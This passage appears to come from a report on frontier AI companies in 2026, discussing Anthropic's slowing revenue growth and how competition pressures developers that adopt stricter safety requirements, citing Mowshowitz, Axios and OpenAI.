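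Slower growth is no easier to interpret. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. These figures and the filed first-half total of $16.29 billion imply that revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users who disliked three Claude models. He also mentions strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data, and claims that demand dips in summer. Any of these could have produced the same growth rate.

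Competition also means that a developer can lose business if it protects its reputation alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it stops using AI to improve AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements delay new models. During such a delay, customers can buy from a competitor that has not adopted the same requirements.
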